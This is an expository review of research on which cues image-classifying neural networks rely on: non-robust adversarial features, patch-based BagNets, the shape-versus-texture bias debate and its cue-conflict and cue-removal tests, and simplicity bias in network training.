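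Such cues can be very accurate. Suppose that, before any rescaling, a faint cue averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a strong cue averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint cue is right about 98 per cent of the time and the strong one about 84 per cent. But changing the faint cue by 0.2 is enough to move it from a typical dog's value to a typical cat's. A loss that doesn't account for attacks favours the faint cue. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a small convolutional network and simplified data, that standard training mainly learns the non-robust cue even when a robust one is present.

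In the relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose each image's new label, the target of the alteration, in two ways:

- In one version they chose the target at random, so that what a person sees in the picture was almost no help in predicting the new label.
- In the other they used a fixed scheme, for example turning every dog into a cat. What a person sees then predicted the new label perfectly well in training, but a network that learned to use it would be wrong on ordinary photographs.

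On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on the relabelled images scored 63.3 per cent on the ordinary test with random targets and 43.7 per cent with the fixed scheme, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 87.9, 64.4 and 96.6 per cent. The fixed scheme is the harder test. With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from faint traces of the target's visible cues, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. With the fixed scheme, relying on the visible content of the original photographs lowers the network's score, yet the network still scored far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

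These accuracies measure how predictive the invisible patterns are on their own, not how much they add for a network that can also use ears and tails. The two measures differed greatly in the example with two correlated cues. Another of the 2019 experiments comes closer to measuring what the patterns add. The researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the cues used by a robust network, which they had trained to resist adversarial changes. A network trained normally on the rebuilt images scored about 85 per cent on the original test, according to figures quoted by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The missing ten points are not a clean measure of what non-robust cues add, because rebuilding an image may damage it in other ways and doesn't remove those cues completely. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are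 Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found that a network trained on rebuilt images kept only 2.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for one trained to resist attacks.

Crawford and colleagues also confirmed the relabelling result, but they argue that it covers only some adversarial examples. They trained several copies of a network from different random seeds and checked whether an alteration that fooled one copy also changed the outputs of the others. They took alterations that did so to exploit a cue in the data, and called the rest adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one network's parameters. Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited shared cues.

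The difference showed up when they flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the altered images, as they had during training. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. Images made to fool one copy of the network but not the others went back to the right label about 86 per cent of the time. Preetum Nakkiran had found in 2019 that training on relabelled images of this second kind doesn't produce a network that works on ordinary photographs. The training data never rewarded these blind spots, so they count as errors even by the Bayes-optimal classifier's standard. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

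Li and colleagues question the other kind, the patterns that do carry information. They trained networks on these patterns with methods that don't use labels, such as contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize two altered versions of the same image, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, networks trained on images with non-robust cues reached 0.645 of the natural accuracy under ordinary supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. For robust cues the figures were 0.880 and 0.861.

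Li and colleagues conclude from this that non-robust cues are not "truly useful" and are more like shortcuts specific to one way of learning. That goes further than their evidence. Predictivity is a property of the data, so a pattern doesn't become less predictive because a diffusion model fails to pick it up. The patterns also came from a supervised network, which may favour supervised learners. Their results do show that these cues are easy for some learners to extract and hard for others.

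### Fingers and fish

A second well-known result from 2019 concerns cues that anyone can see. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge tested how well a network could classify photographs without any information about how their parts fit together. They modified a standard convolutional network to look at small square patches one at a time. The resulting BagNet scores how strongly each patch points to each class, then averages these scores over the whole image. The arrangement of the patches makes no difference, and five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than one complete bicycle.

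The photographs were 224 pixels wide. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the BagNet's five best guesses included the right label for 87.6 per cent of test images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet, a 2012 network that was not limited to small patches. Some of the most informative patches were not part of the object. The network often recognized the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people like to hold up their catch for the camera. It recognized book jackets by their lettering and so confused them with printed T-shirts.

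Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks can classify ImageNet images without learning how an object's parts fit together, since "local image features are enough". Those features were enough only for 87.6 per cent accuracy, with five guesses allowed per image. Still, the finding is about the photographs, so it will hold when better networks appear.

The evidence on whether ordinary networks work like a BagNet was already mixed in 2019. The accuracy of one older network, VGG-16, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent when the researchers scrambled the images into textures that people found much harder to recognize. But deeper and more accurate networks responded more to combinations of distant parts. The scrambling method didn't work for those networks, so there was no equivalent test of them.

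It is fairly easy to decide what to do about the fingers, because anyone can see that they are not part of the fish and can guess where they will be missing, such as in underwater photographs. People cannot guess where a pattern will be missing if they cannot see the pattern in the first place.

### Error or discovery?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects these invisible patterns with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support both descriptions equally, yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue after that date. Goodman thought people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped human perception, so the similarities that seem natural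 to people tend to be ones that helped their ancestors survive.

A network doesn't share that history. But Quine's defence was practical, so it covers any pattern that keeps predicting well. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold through patterns spread across the whole molecule, which people may never grasp. If those patterns allow better prediction and control, a follower of Quine has little reason to reject them for being unfamiliar.

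Buckner points out that a predictive pattern can also be an artefact, produced by the way an instrument or a brain processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light comes from, but the scene contains no such shape. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. He had no auras anywhere else during his stay, so the aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest. But it wasn't a property of the forest, and medication could have removed it while the forest stayed the same.

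Yet a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares. He proposes three ways to make progress: finding out which design choices in a network produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether acting on the pattern changes anything else in the world.

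Li and colleagues in effect carried out the second of these checks, and their result makes an artefact more likely. It isn't decisive, because a method may miss a real pattern that it is unable to detect. The comparison by Crawford and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point. Their copies differed only in the random seed, so an artefact caused by something the copies share would appear in all of them. None of these studies attempted the third check.

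Some patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust cues are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Buckner mentions experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people did well above chance at guessing the labels networks would give many adversarial images. The philosopher Florian Boge replies that those images were a favourable selection and that others remain baffling.

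Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more worried about patterns that are real. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to slight, unintended signals from its trainer. Researchers often use its name for networks that succeed through a shortcut. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network relies on something that people can't recognize but that is present throughout a large body of data and very useful for prediction and discovery. Scientists would then have correct predictions without the concepts to understand them.

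Boge's evidence comes from physics. A network called SciNet learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum, and two of its internal units tracked the spring constant and the damping constant, which physicists use but nobody had given the network. In a study of simulated particle collisions, researchers removed the information about a particle's mass from the data, and in one version of the task the network then did no better than chance. In both cases, however, the researchers knew what to look for. The examples show that a network can find a real quantity without help, but they don't show that any network has found one that scientists lack. Boge argues that this problem could easily arise, without claiming that it has been shown to exist.

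Even if it does arise, someone would still have to tell the smart horse from the clever one, and both give the right answers at home. The break-even calculation requires an estimate of p. The owners of the cow classifier can get a rough one by asking farmers where the animals will stand. For a pattern that nobody can describe, they would have to collect data under new conditions and see whether the pattern holds, without knowing which conditions are likely to break it. If someone is deliberately altering the images, p is easier to estimate. The attacker will look for cues that a tiny change can reverse, and p for those cues is close to one.

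## Measuring which cues a trained network uses

Working out the ideal use of a cue does not show how a particular network uses it. Large networks have too many parameters for researchers to find the answer by reading them, so researchers change the input and record how the output changes. They can make two cues conflict and see which one the network follows, or remove one cue and count the extra mistakes. On the most studied question of this kind, whether image classifiers rely on an object's shape or its surface texture, these two methods have led to papers whose titles make opposite claims.

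### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognize an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that have the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Their cue-conflict test has five steps:

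1. Collect 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. Collect 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A texture can be an animal's fur or, for manufactured things, a crowd of bottles or clocks.
2. Replace any picture that one of the networks under test gets wrong, so that each cue is known to work without a rival.
3. Merge object pictures with texture pictures by style transfer. This method alters an image until a network's internal responses match the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of the other. The researchers made 1,280 such images.
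4. Show the images to the networks, and translate each answer from the 1,000 ImageNet classes into one of the 16 categories.
5. Leave out images whose shape and texture belong to the same category. Count the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t), ignore all others, and compute

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Ten people sorted the same images. They saw each one for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

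The people had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often use as a standard test case. Among three older networks, VGG-16 had a shape bias of 17.2 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the experimenters asked them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

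The choice of images affected the results even in this first study. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but this was hard to interpret because the networks had trained on photographs and had never seen anything like a drawing. The researchers also made conflict images by cutting an object's outline from a sheet of texture, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker on these.

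Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself leads networks to rely on texture, since networks restricted to small patches classify its images fairly well. They repainted all the images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, which shows that the architecture can use shape. They asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" and described the strategy of the network trained on the original images as a possible shortcut.

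This explains why a network might learn nothing beyond texture, but not why it learns texture first, because shape also predicts ImageNet labels well. The network trained on repainted images had the right label among its five best guesses for 82.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 92.9 per cent for the normally trained one. Some of the first network's accuracy may come from earlier training, because it started with the parameters of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

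The paper also argued that relying on shape makes networks more robust. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of damage to images, such as noise, fog and blur, a network trained on both ordinary and repainted images had an error score of 69.3, against 76.7 for the ordinary network. But the network trained only on repainted images scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary one, despite its strong preference for shape. The gain on this benchmark therefore needs another explanation, perhaps the greater variety of the combined training data.

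### What changes the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first asked whether shape is harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to sort conflict images by shape and, separately, by texture, using from 5 to 100 per cent of the available examples. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. Both cues are letters, and a perfect learner would do equally well with either. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do so.

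A rational explanation of texture bias needs this kind of separate measurement, and the result counts against the idea that shape is always the harder cue to learn. It doesn't settle the question for photographs, because a cat's outline changes whenever the cat moves, whereas a tilted letter keeps its form.

Hermann and colleagues then examined how people train networks on ImageNet. Designers usually alter the training images at random, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to get more variety from the same collection. This practice, called data augmentation, changes the training distribution and therefore the ideal use of each cue. The researchers added several alterations to the training of a ResNet-50 one at a time, so each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

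| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

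Colour distortion and blur together raised the shape bias by 11 percentage points without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. The later changes doubled the shape bias but lowered accuracy by almost six points. Part of the preference for texture therefore seems to help on ImageNet and part seems to make no difference, as one would expect of an underspecified task. The shape bias is also a poor guide to performance on sketches, which have little texture. Most of the improvement on sketches came from colour distortion, and performance hardly improved as the shape bias rose from 31 to 62 per cent.

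Changing the training objective had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels in the usual way. SimCLR, a contrastive method, reached 37.0 per cent. But SimCLR uses its own image alterations, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

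Architecture also mattered less than the images. A network that replaced convolution with attention, an operation that weighs parts of an image by their content and position, had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for a matching convolutional network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9 to 36.7 per cent.

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode their shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read both cues from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. The classifiers identified the texture of the conflict images 80.9 per cent of the time and the shape 66.2 per cent, where chance was about 6 per cent. Accuracy for shape fell after the next step, in which the network averages its responses over the whole image.

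### Can random crops explain texture bias?

A standard random crop keeps from 8 to 100 per cent of an image and enlarges it to full size. This suggests a simple explanation of texture bias. A small crop often cuts off a cat's outline but keeps some of its fur, so the training data contain a stable texture for each class but no stable shape, and the network has to use texture. On this view, the networks modelled on the primate visual system are further evidence that architecture isn't the cause, since they rely on texture too. More natural crops should then lead networks to rely on shape, as people do.

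Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures on random crops and on a fixed central part of each image, and their results support a weaker version of this argument.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crop | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, central crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
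| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Central crops raised the shape bias of every network, but all four still chose texture most of the time. A ResNet-50 chose shape more often than texture only when the researchers combined large crops with frequent changes of colour, blur and noise. Random crops alone don't determine how much a network uses texture, because the learner matters as well as the data, as it did with the stars and moons. With the same kind of crops, AlexNet's shape bias was more than twice that of VGG-16.

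Designers are responsible for the part of the texture bias that comes from cropping. They crop training images because it improves accuracy, by about six points for ResNet-50. A network that relies more on texture as a result has adapted to the cropped images its designers trained it on, rather than to the whole photographs they may have in mind.

### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later questioned the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. The elephant skin also covers the wall behind the cat, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image gets much more for "elephant" than for "cat". Style transfer also carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. The people in the original experiment answered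 by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. Some of the human preference for shape in this test may therefore come from textures that people could hardly recognize.

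The shape bias score also leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that matches the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent therefore has the same shape bias as one that matches them in 80 and 20 per cent. The ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Hermann and colleagues matched the shape in 11.7 per cent of images and the texture in 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias of 19.5 per cent is calculated without the other 40 per cent of its answers.

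The set of permitted answers also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. When they counted only the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. With the same networks and images, shape's share of the matching answers rose from about one sixth to two fifths.

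REFINED-BIAS, which replaces the older test, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories are easiest to recognize by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten by texture, such as a strawberry. Each image is meant to show only one cue. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right label in the network's ranking of all classes, so a right label in second place counts 0.5. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 by this measure, compared with 0.77 in the older test.

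The new benchmark corrects problems with the quality of the cues and the way of counting, but it also measures something different, namely how well a network can use shape or texture without a competing cue. A network could do equally well with both and still follow texture whenever the two disagree, so a balanced score doesn't refute the 2018 result.

### Preference and reliance

A classifier can score zero for shape bias on a conflict test and still be optimal. In the previous section's example of cows and camels, the Bayes-optimal classifier always relied on background, so its shape bias, measured against background instead of texture, would be 0 per cent.

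Suppose two networks both get that score on the conflict test. The first has learned both cues and uses shape when the background is uninformative, while the second has learned only the background. If an experimenter replaces every background with plain grey, the first can still use shape and gets 90 per cent right, while the second drops to 50 per cent. The conflict test could not have distinguished them, however many images it used. It measures preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, whereas removing a cue measures reliance, meaning how much the network's performance on ordinary images depends on that cue.

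Removing a cue can also mislead. If either of two cues is enough by itself, removing just one does not lower accuracy, so a network that uses both will seem to rely on neither. Experimenters can detect this by removing both cues together.

To show that a network uses a cue irrationally by the standard of the training distribution, one must compare how much the network and the Bayes-optimal classifier each rely on that cue in ordinary images. The network's preference when cues conflict can't replace either quantity. Cats with elephant skin almost never occur in the training distribution, so the network's answers to them have almost no effect on the training loss. The experimenters were right to tell people that there was no correct answer, and the same applies to the networks. Preference under conflict does matter by the standard of the environment where the network will be used, if such conflicts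 occur there.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by weakening that cue and leaving the others as intact as possible. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them. They used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, to also disrupt local shape, the form of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely spares edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The people chose from a list of words instead of icons.

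The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, which the conflict test may have counted as texture. Better training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. But EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe and did no better than the basic ResNet-50. A network trained on 400 million captioned images came closest to people.

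The researchers picked most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues at once, so a network can lose one of them and still answer correctly. This may have made the networks, and ResNet-50 in particular, look less dependent on texture than they are.

A further analysis covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, a ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Removing texture reduced accuracy more than in the main experiment, although choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder than choosing among 16. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, spiders' webs and guacamole.

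Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges to the image. To test the effect of these edges alone, the researchers drew the lines from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto images whose tiles they had left in place. The basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54 with the lines alone and to 0.07 with shuffled tiles. Part of what looks like reliance on local shape is therefore sensitivity to an unfamiliar pattern. The lines lower the score considerably, but shuffling the tiles lowers it much more.

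### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 networks trained on five collections of photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite images. On average, networks for photographs depended most on local shape. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Removing texture reduced performance the most in networks for satellite images. Farmland and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so the satellite result is roughly what one would expect if networks use the cues that are most useful in their training data.

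The agreement is encouraging for the rational view, but the researchers explained the results after seeing them and didn't measure how predictive each cue was in each collection. Without those measurements, they could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily. Bowers and Davis made a similar complaint about Bayesian models of the mind.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, compared how much networks relied on different cues with how predictive those cues were, in fields where texture matters most. An image can be split into coarse components, which vary slowly across it, and fine ones, which carry the detail. The networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse components, even though the finer ones were more predictive. When the researchers removed those coarse components from the training and test images, accuracy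 rose by up to 10 per cent on data like the training data and by up to 40 per cent on shifted data.

These are the largest gains, not typical ones. But where accuracy rose on data like the training data, relying on the cue had been a mistake by the Bayes-optimal standard. It is also hard to defend as the best choice given a limited sample, since networks did better with the same examples once the cue was removed.

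### Removing equal amounts

Comparing losses from different treatments raises a further problem. If shuffling tiles destroys more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog than smoothing does, a network will lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relies on both cues equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on a common scale. They described each image with fixed mathematical filters, independent of any of the networks, and calculated

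J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories.

A high J means the categories form tight, well-separated groups. A treatment's damage is 1 − J(treated)/J(clean). For example, if J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which reduces texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which disrupts shape. When the two did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They take this as support for the view that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to Burgert's result.

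They are right that losses from unequal treatments can't be compared directly, but their calibration may not be what reversed the result. They also replaced the shuffled tiles with warping, which leaves no artificial edges and often keeps small parts recognizable. In a first comparison before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 per cent under warping.

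Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, so it doesn't isolate texture either. In the same comparison, it reduced one of the two measures of shape to 0.57 of its value for clean images. The filter in Burgert's main experiment preserved edges considerably better. The common scale is also limited, because it registers only the differences between categories that the chosen filters detect. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on the treatments, models, images and filters they used.

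### Is texture bias irrational?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than either of the two opposing titles. When style transfer gives an image conflicting cues, ordinary networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture, while people classify it by shape. Critics have cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on this difference. On ordinary photographs, the same networks use both shape and texture, and which they rely on more depends on how the experimenter removes each cue. The networks have also learned a good deal about shape that their answers to conflict images don't reveal.

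None of this shows that the networks use texture irrationally, because nobody has measured how much accuracy the best possible classifier would lose from the same blur or shuffling. People are a poor substitute for that classifier because they learned to see in a world with moving objects and changing light, and they never had to tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in their coats.

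A ResNet-50 with modern training classified 80.4 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 74 per cent for the basic one, and its accuracy held up far better when image tiles were shuffled. Since the two networks have the same architecture, the basic network's near-collapse under shuffling can't be due to a lack of capacity. The comparison is imperfect because the modern recipe blanks out or replaces parts of the training images, which may have prepared the network for shuffled tiles without changing how it uses intact photographs.

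The experiments with altered training images come closest to separating the cue use that the data require from the network's own bias. The network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations had a shape bias of 40.4 per cent, against 21.9 per cent for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on ImageNet was no lower (76.3 against 75.8 per cent). At least that much of the ordinary network's reliance on texture therefore did not improve accuracy on the training distribution. This reliance is not an error by the Bayes-optimal standard, but the loss can't explain it either, so the explanation has to come from how networks learn.

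## Why networks prefer cues that are easy to extract

Researchers often explain a preference like the one for texture by the cue's availability, meaning how easily a given learner can extract and use it, regardless of how well it predicts the label. If two cues predict equally well, availability only decides which one the network relies on. Relying on an available cue is harder to explain as rational when that cue predicts worse than another, or adds no predictive information to it. Researchers have found both cases in experiments and proved that both must happen in some simple cases.

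### Cues that predict equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses training sets in which each of several cues predicts the label perfectly. The images show simple shapes on a black background. In training, their colour, size, shape and orientation always change together, so one class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue triangles. The test images mix these properties. With three classes, a network that relies only on colour scores 100 per cent when the experimenters label the test images by colour, and 33 per cent when they label them by any other property.

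A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer (an image network built on attention) all strongly preferred colour to the other cues. The ranking of cues hardly changed over ten training runs with different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues had reported cases in which the seed determines the shortcut, but here something more stable determined which of the equally predictive cues the networks used.

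Scimeca and colleagues measured how hard each cue is to learn by training ResNets of different sizes on one property at a time. They recorded the smallest network that could learn the training labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. When the cues competed, the standard ResNet preferred them in the same order. Because the researchers measured difficulty separately from preference, it isn't circular to explain the preference by how easy the cues are to learn.

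They connect the result with a theory about randomly chosen parameters. Roughly, the probability that such parameters produce a function f is at most 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the parameter space than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Someone whose prior favours simple rules would also be right to bet on colour in this experiment.

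Some preferences are visible before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers of networks whose parameters were still random. The classifiers could read off an object's colour most easily, then its shape, then its texture. After the networks were trained on images in which two of these cues predicted the label perfectly, colour was still easier to read off than shape, and shape easier than texture. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less readable cue harder to read off than it had been before. Shape was easier to read off than texture in these experiments, but networks trained on ImageNet favour texture when the two conflict, so a cue's availability depends on the particular images as well as the kind of cue.

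### Easier cues that predict worse

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs only one piece if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, but four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

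Their synthetic examples have 50 cues, one linear and 49 with five bands, and each cue predicts the label perfectly on its own. Shuffling the linear cue's values among the examples reduced the accuracy of trained networks to chance, while shuffling the other 49 cues did not change it. The researchers also made the linear cue uninformative for 10 per cent of the examples, which capped the accuracy of any rule based on it at 95 per cent. The networks still relied on it alone, although any one of the other cues would have given 100 per cent accuracy.

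This is a clear error by the Bayes-optimal standard. Limited capacity doesn't explain it, because networks learn the five-band cues quickly when no easier cue competes with them. But the data are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens elsewhere. They also tested pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks relied on the digit. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use data in which cues are relatively easy to define. They give a general definition for networks with one layer between input and output.

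Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect with strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string held an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half held a harder cue based on XOR, which is true when two digits differ, and neither digit is informative on its own. The harder cue was right 90 per cent of the time, but in some cases a less accurate easy cue suppressed it. The networks had only 256 training examples, however, so relying less on the harder cue may have been partly justified.

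### Making a cue easier without making it better

The easier cue in these experiments also needed a simpler rule. Hermann and colleagues separated the two in 2023, using the pairs of bell-shaped cues for which the ideal weights follow from a short formula. They hid each pair in an input of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and the core cue, and w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c, called amplification, control how large each cue appears in the input. Amplifying a cue is like recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres. The numbers get larger, but they carry the same information, and a linear rule can compensate with a smaller weight. Amplification also covers repetition, as when a cue fills many pixels.

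The researchers could also make a cue harder to recover by passing it through a random network with one or more layers, which they call nesting. Each extra layer increases the difficulty. Neither operation changes how often the cue is right, so the ideal reliance on it stays the same.

To measure a network's actual reliance, they tested it on a grid of 900 inputs that covers all combinations of 30 shortcut values and 30 core values. With ŷ equal to 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and n the number of test inputs,

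reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ).

A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core cue scores −1. A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the score of the Bayes-optimal classifier. For cues with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and a correlation of 0.6, the Bayes-optimal classifier scores roughly −0.7. A rule that weights both cues equally scores roughly −0.2, so its shortcut bias is about 0.5, although it is almost as accurate as the Bayes-optimal classifier on the training distribution.

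The standard network in these experiments had eight layers and learned from 3,200 examples. The results are averages over ten runs, or three for nesting:

- When both cues had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the amplified one.
- With enough amplification, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core cue. One network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.
- When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core cue and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias.
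- Networks with linear units showed little bias. Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, showed much more, even with a single hidden layer.
- Networks preferred a cue with little nesting to one buried under more layers.

The comparison with linear networks is the most informative of these results. Because the linear networks learned from the same examples, neither a shortage of data nor amplification alone can explain the bias of the ReLU networks. However, the ideal rule for these data is linear, which gives linear networks an advantage they would lose on many other tasks. The result therefore shows that ReLU networks make poor use of these samples, but not that they are worse learners in general.

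The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the values of the two cues. The circle encoded the shortcut, and the network's shortcut bias rose as they enlarged it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on it too much even if the square predicted the label better. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds so readily, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

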